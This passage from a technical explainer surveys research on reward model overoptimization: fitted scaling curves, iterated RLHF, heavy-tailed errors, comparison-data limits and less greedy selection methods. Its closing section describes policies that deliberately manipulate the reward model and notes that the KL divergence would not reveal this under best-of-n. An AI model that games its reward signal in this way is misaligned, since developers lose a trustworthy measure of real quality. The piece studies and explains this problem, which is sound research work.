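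The last result also shows why a shared model family is a problem. The gold judge was itself a Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning, and Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that it may have shared the preferences of the similar proxies. When they had a different, larger Qwen3 model judge the stories, it preferred those from the similar proxies' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was at its peak, 94 percent of its stories began with the same line, which human readers would probably have marked down.

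Other experiments avoid this overlap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model based on Llama with Qwen3 proxies, though they too left human preferences to future work. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) replaced the gold model with a check that runs the answer. When a learned verifier was used to choose among the answers, the true score peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048. When the check itself was used to choose, the score kept rising to 0.83. The fall can't be an artifact of two similar reward models, because the true score came from running the answers. It also looks steeper than the best-of-n formula allows, since a curve that peaks at n = 512 should lose only a few percent of its gain by n = 2,048.

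Choi and colleagues come closest to testing the curve with human judgments. They used datasets in which several people had rated the same texts. In one set of tests, the proxy was a single rater's scores and the truth was the average of the other raters' scores. They estimated A and B from 30 percent of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest. For a set of rated summaries, the average gain at 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points. The predictions were off by 0.017 on average, or 0.031 without the B term. Human ratings support the early part of the curve, including its first bend. But these tests stop well before any fall, since even best-of-2 amounts to 0.19 nats. Evidence of a fall in human judgments comes mainly from the 2020 summarization experiments, which had too few points to establish a formula.

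### Repeating the process

Developers often collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what this should achieve. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, α and β stay the same, and the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

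This adds βd ln k to the gain from a single round over the same distance. In the invented example, one round of reinforcement learning that reaches 121 nats gains nothing, while two rounds covering the same total distance d would gain about 1.9. The formula can't hold for very many rounds, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as k increases.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia policy, Pythia proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences for every way of combining the data that was tried, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons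 from all rounds so far worked best.

This success does not confirm the formula, because the distances do not accumulate when training restarts. The gains came from better reward models, whereas Gao and colleagues had assumed that α and β stay fixed. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous policy, which is closer to what the formula describes. That policy did not recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. However, the formula assumes short rounds, and these ran long enough to overshoot the peak before anyone collected new labels.

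## Why the true score falls, and when it need not

The fitted curves describe the fall in the true score but do not explain it. One can write any proxy score as the true score plus an error, and the explanations differ in their assumptions about the error.

### Noise alone

Let X be an answer's true score and Z the proxy's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. In the simplest case, X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues prove that answers with proxy score c then have an average true score of

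$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The term in parentheses is how far the proxy score exceeds its average. The fraction is the share of that excess that is real.

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy score is, on average, a gain in the true score. This is because X and Z have the same distribution around their averages, so if we know only their sum, we should expect each to contribute equally to its distance from the average. With a standard deviation of 1 for both, best-of-10 selects an answer that is on average 2.2 points above the mean on the proxy score and 1.1 points above the mean on the true score. For best-of-1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3.

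The proxy score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but the true score keeps rising. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient but not harmful. Because the gold scores in the 2022 experiments did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

They use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification, which has four types based on why the proxy diverges from the goal.

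Noise produces the regressional type. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Discounting high scores, as the formula above does, can correct for this.

The extremal type arises when selection reaches answers unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search for high scores will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* compares the extremal type to extrapolation and the regressional type to interpolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because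 behavior changes sharply.

In the causal type, the proxy tracks something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect this type to look much like noise in their experiments. In the adversarial type, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy.

They then interpret their fitted formulas in these terms. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, while α sets the initial slope of the gold score. They attribute the gap between the two slopes to noise, and the gold score's downward bend, β, mostly to extremal failure. This fits the finding that β shrinks as reward models grow, if larger models handle unfamiliar answers better. In their formula for repeated rounds of labeling, extra rounds add a term proportional to β but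 do not change α, so fresh labels should reduce extremal failures but not the loss to noise.

The experiments did not test this interpretation. Gao and colleagues did not measure the noise in their proxies separately, or check whether the answers that lowered the gold score were unlike the training data. A rough count suggests that extremal failure is possible even in best-of-n, which only picks from the reference policy's answers. The winner of 60,000 draws usually comes from around the top 1/60,000 of answers by proxy score. The proxies were trained on at most 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 answers, and only about three of those would rank that high.

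### Errors with heavy tails

Errors could also be unrelated to quality but extreme more often than under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's answers have heavy-tailed proxy scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

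Such a policy behaves like the reference policy almost all the time and very rarely gives an answer with an enormous proxy score. Suppose the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their probability to 1 percent increases the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Raising the probability of scores above one million to 1 in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Answers with higher scores are much rarer under the reference policy, but the new policy needs so few of them that the divergence shrinks toward zero. If the true score has light tails, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the policy can reach a huge average proxy score with almost no gain in true score.

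With light tails, making extreme scores more likely can't raise the average much without a large KL divergence from the original distribution. For example, if the probability of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to 1 percent increases the average by about 10 but produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only the answers that score above a threshold on the proxy, which is closer to best-of-n. If the errors are independent of the true score and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score of the kept answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that normal errors produce only a very weak Goodhart effect, while power-law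 errors with a thicker tail than the goal's make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

Heavy-tailed noise can therefore make the average true score rise and then fall, but it cannot push the average below its starting level unless the errors depend on the true score. If they are independent, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold.

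Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from the Llama model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and no search can cover all possible sequences.

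They also prove that if the true score has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the average true score grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. Since the 2022 gold scores fell, they suggest that error and true score were not independent, perhaps because answers with large errors had features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

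Another explanation remains, because the theorem describes only the limit of ever stronger optimization, not what happens before it. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality. This error is independent of the true score and bounded, so it has no heavy tail. The table compares this error with the earlier case of normal noise, where the error varies as much as the true score. Gains are in standard deviations of the true score.

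| n | True gain with normal noise | True gain with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

A pool of 100 answers usually contains none that benefit from the fault, but a pool of 3,000 nearly always contains a few, and one of them is chosen. In much larger pools, so many answers get the bonus that choosing the best of them raises the true score again. An experiment that stopped at n = 3,000 would show an ordinary rise and fall. On a random sample of answers, the faulty proxy would also look better than the noisy one, since its correlation with the true score would be 0.95 rather than 0.71.

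### How much the comparisons can support

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, which also limits what optimizing against it can achieve. Aouad and colleagues derive this limit in a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers admissible, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers. For any policy within a KL budget of K nats, the average true gain Δ satisfies

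$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL half of the proof starts from a base policy that picks answers without knowing their true scores. Under that policy, the chosen answer's score follows the original normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a distribution moves by K nats. For every positive number t, it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

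The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of those yields an average score. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal scores, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

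This limit rises very slowly. Even if every answer is admissible, it is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and only 5.2σ with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow like ln(pM), because a smaller K misses possible gains and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − 1, so n should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The bound predicts that the true score stops rising, but not that it falls. In this model, a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true score given the data would never cause a fall, because it would give every answer missing from the comparisons an average score. The true score falls only if the proxy gives some answers high scores that the data do not justify. The model also treats answers as unrelated, whereas a real reward model generalizes from one answer to similar ones, which the fraction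 p represents only crudely.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels lowered this to about 95 or 96 percent. Replacing best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

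The data clearly rule out the peak's height growing in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the smallest proxy without label noise, R² was 0.992 for √(ln M) and 0.990 for ln M, and with noisy labels ln M fit slightly better. For the larger proxies without label noise, √(ln M) predicted significantly better. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so more comparisons also meant more prompts, and the benefit may come partly from that variety. The fits concern the height of the peak, not its position, so they support the limit on gains more directly than the advice about when to stop.

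### Selecting less greedily

If the true score falls because of a few overrated answers at the top of the proxy's ranking, it should fall less under a method that does not always take the top answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines one such method. It draws n answers and picks one, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the answer's proxy score and λ is a temperature. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives the reference policy. With λ = 1 and two answers whose scores differ by one point, the method picks the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time.

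Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested this on a proxy with a fault of known size. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. When the fault was confined to the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n at the best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10 percent once n reached about 50. They also trained small Pythia models as proxies on a gold model's preferences. The right temperature kept the gold score at its peak in cases where overoptimization appeared, but when the proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best choice was the reference policy itself. A developer needs some true scores to find the right temperature, and could also use them to find the best n.

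Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compared a strong and a weak reward model, with a language model judging true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall. Their theory suggests why, since the guarantee for ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer, however rare, while the guarantee for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of the errors. When the reward model has no error, their guarantees favor ordinary best-of-n.

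In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that a proxy with a small average error can still have large errors on the answers best-of-n selects. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as it was under the reference policy. If the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is ε², its mean squared error on selected answers can therefore reach nε², a typical error of √n·ε. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, that typical error is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. They prove that losses can grow at about this rate in the worst case.

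A small n can also be a problem, because the pool may contain no good answer. The n needed depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy already gives to good answers. Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss for best-of-n shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε.

Huang and colleagues reach that better rate with a pessimistic method, which discounts high scores on rare answers. It weights each answer by how far its proxy score exceeds a cutoff, and a separate setting caps how much more probable any answer can become. With this cap, drawing more answers no longer strengthens the selection. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's did not fall. The true score in this test was whether the answer was correct,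 not a gold model's rating. The ideal setting depends on the proxy's error and on coverage, which developers usually don't know.

These results support the idea that a small number of overrated answers cause the true score to fall. They do not show why the proxy overrates those answers, because less greedy selection should help whether the cause is rare faults, heavy tails or extremal failure.

### When a policy manipulates its proxy

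In all of these explanations, the search finds the proxy's errors by accident. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warn that the fitted curves may break down, possibly abruptly, once models can do so, and they advise caution in extrapolating the curves. The models in use in 2026 are far more capable than the GPT-3 models in those experiments.

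Best-of-n offers little protection against a fall in the true score if the reference policy itself tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's faults. Overrated answers would then be common in the pool, and the true score could fall even at a small n. The KL divergence couldn't be used to detect this, because it depends only on n.
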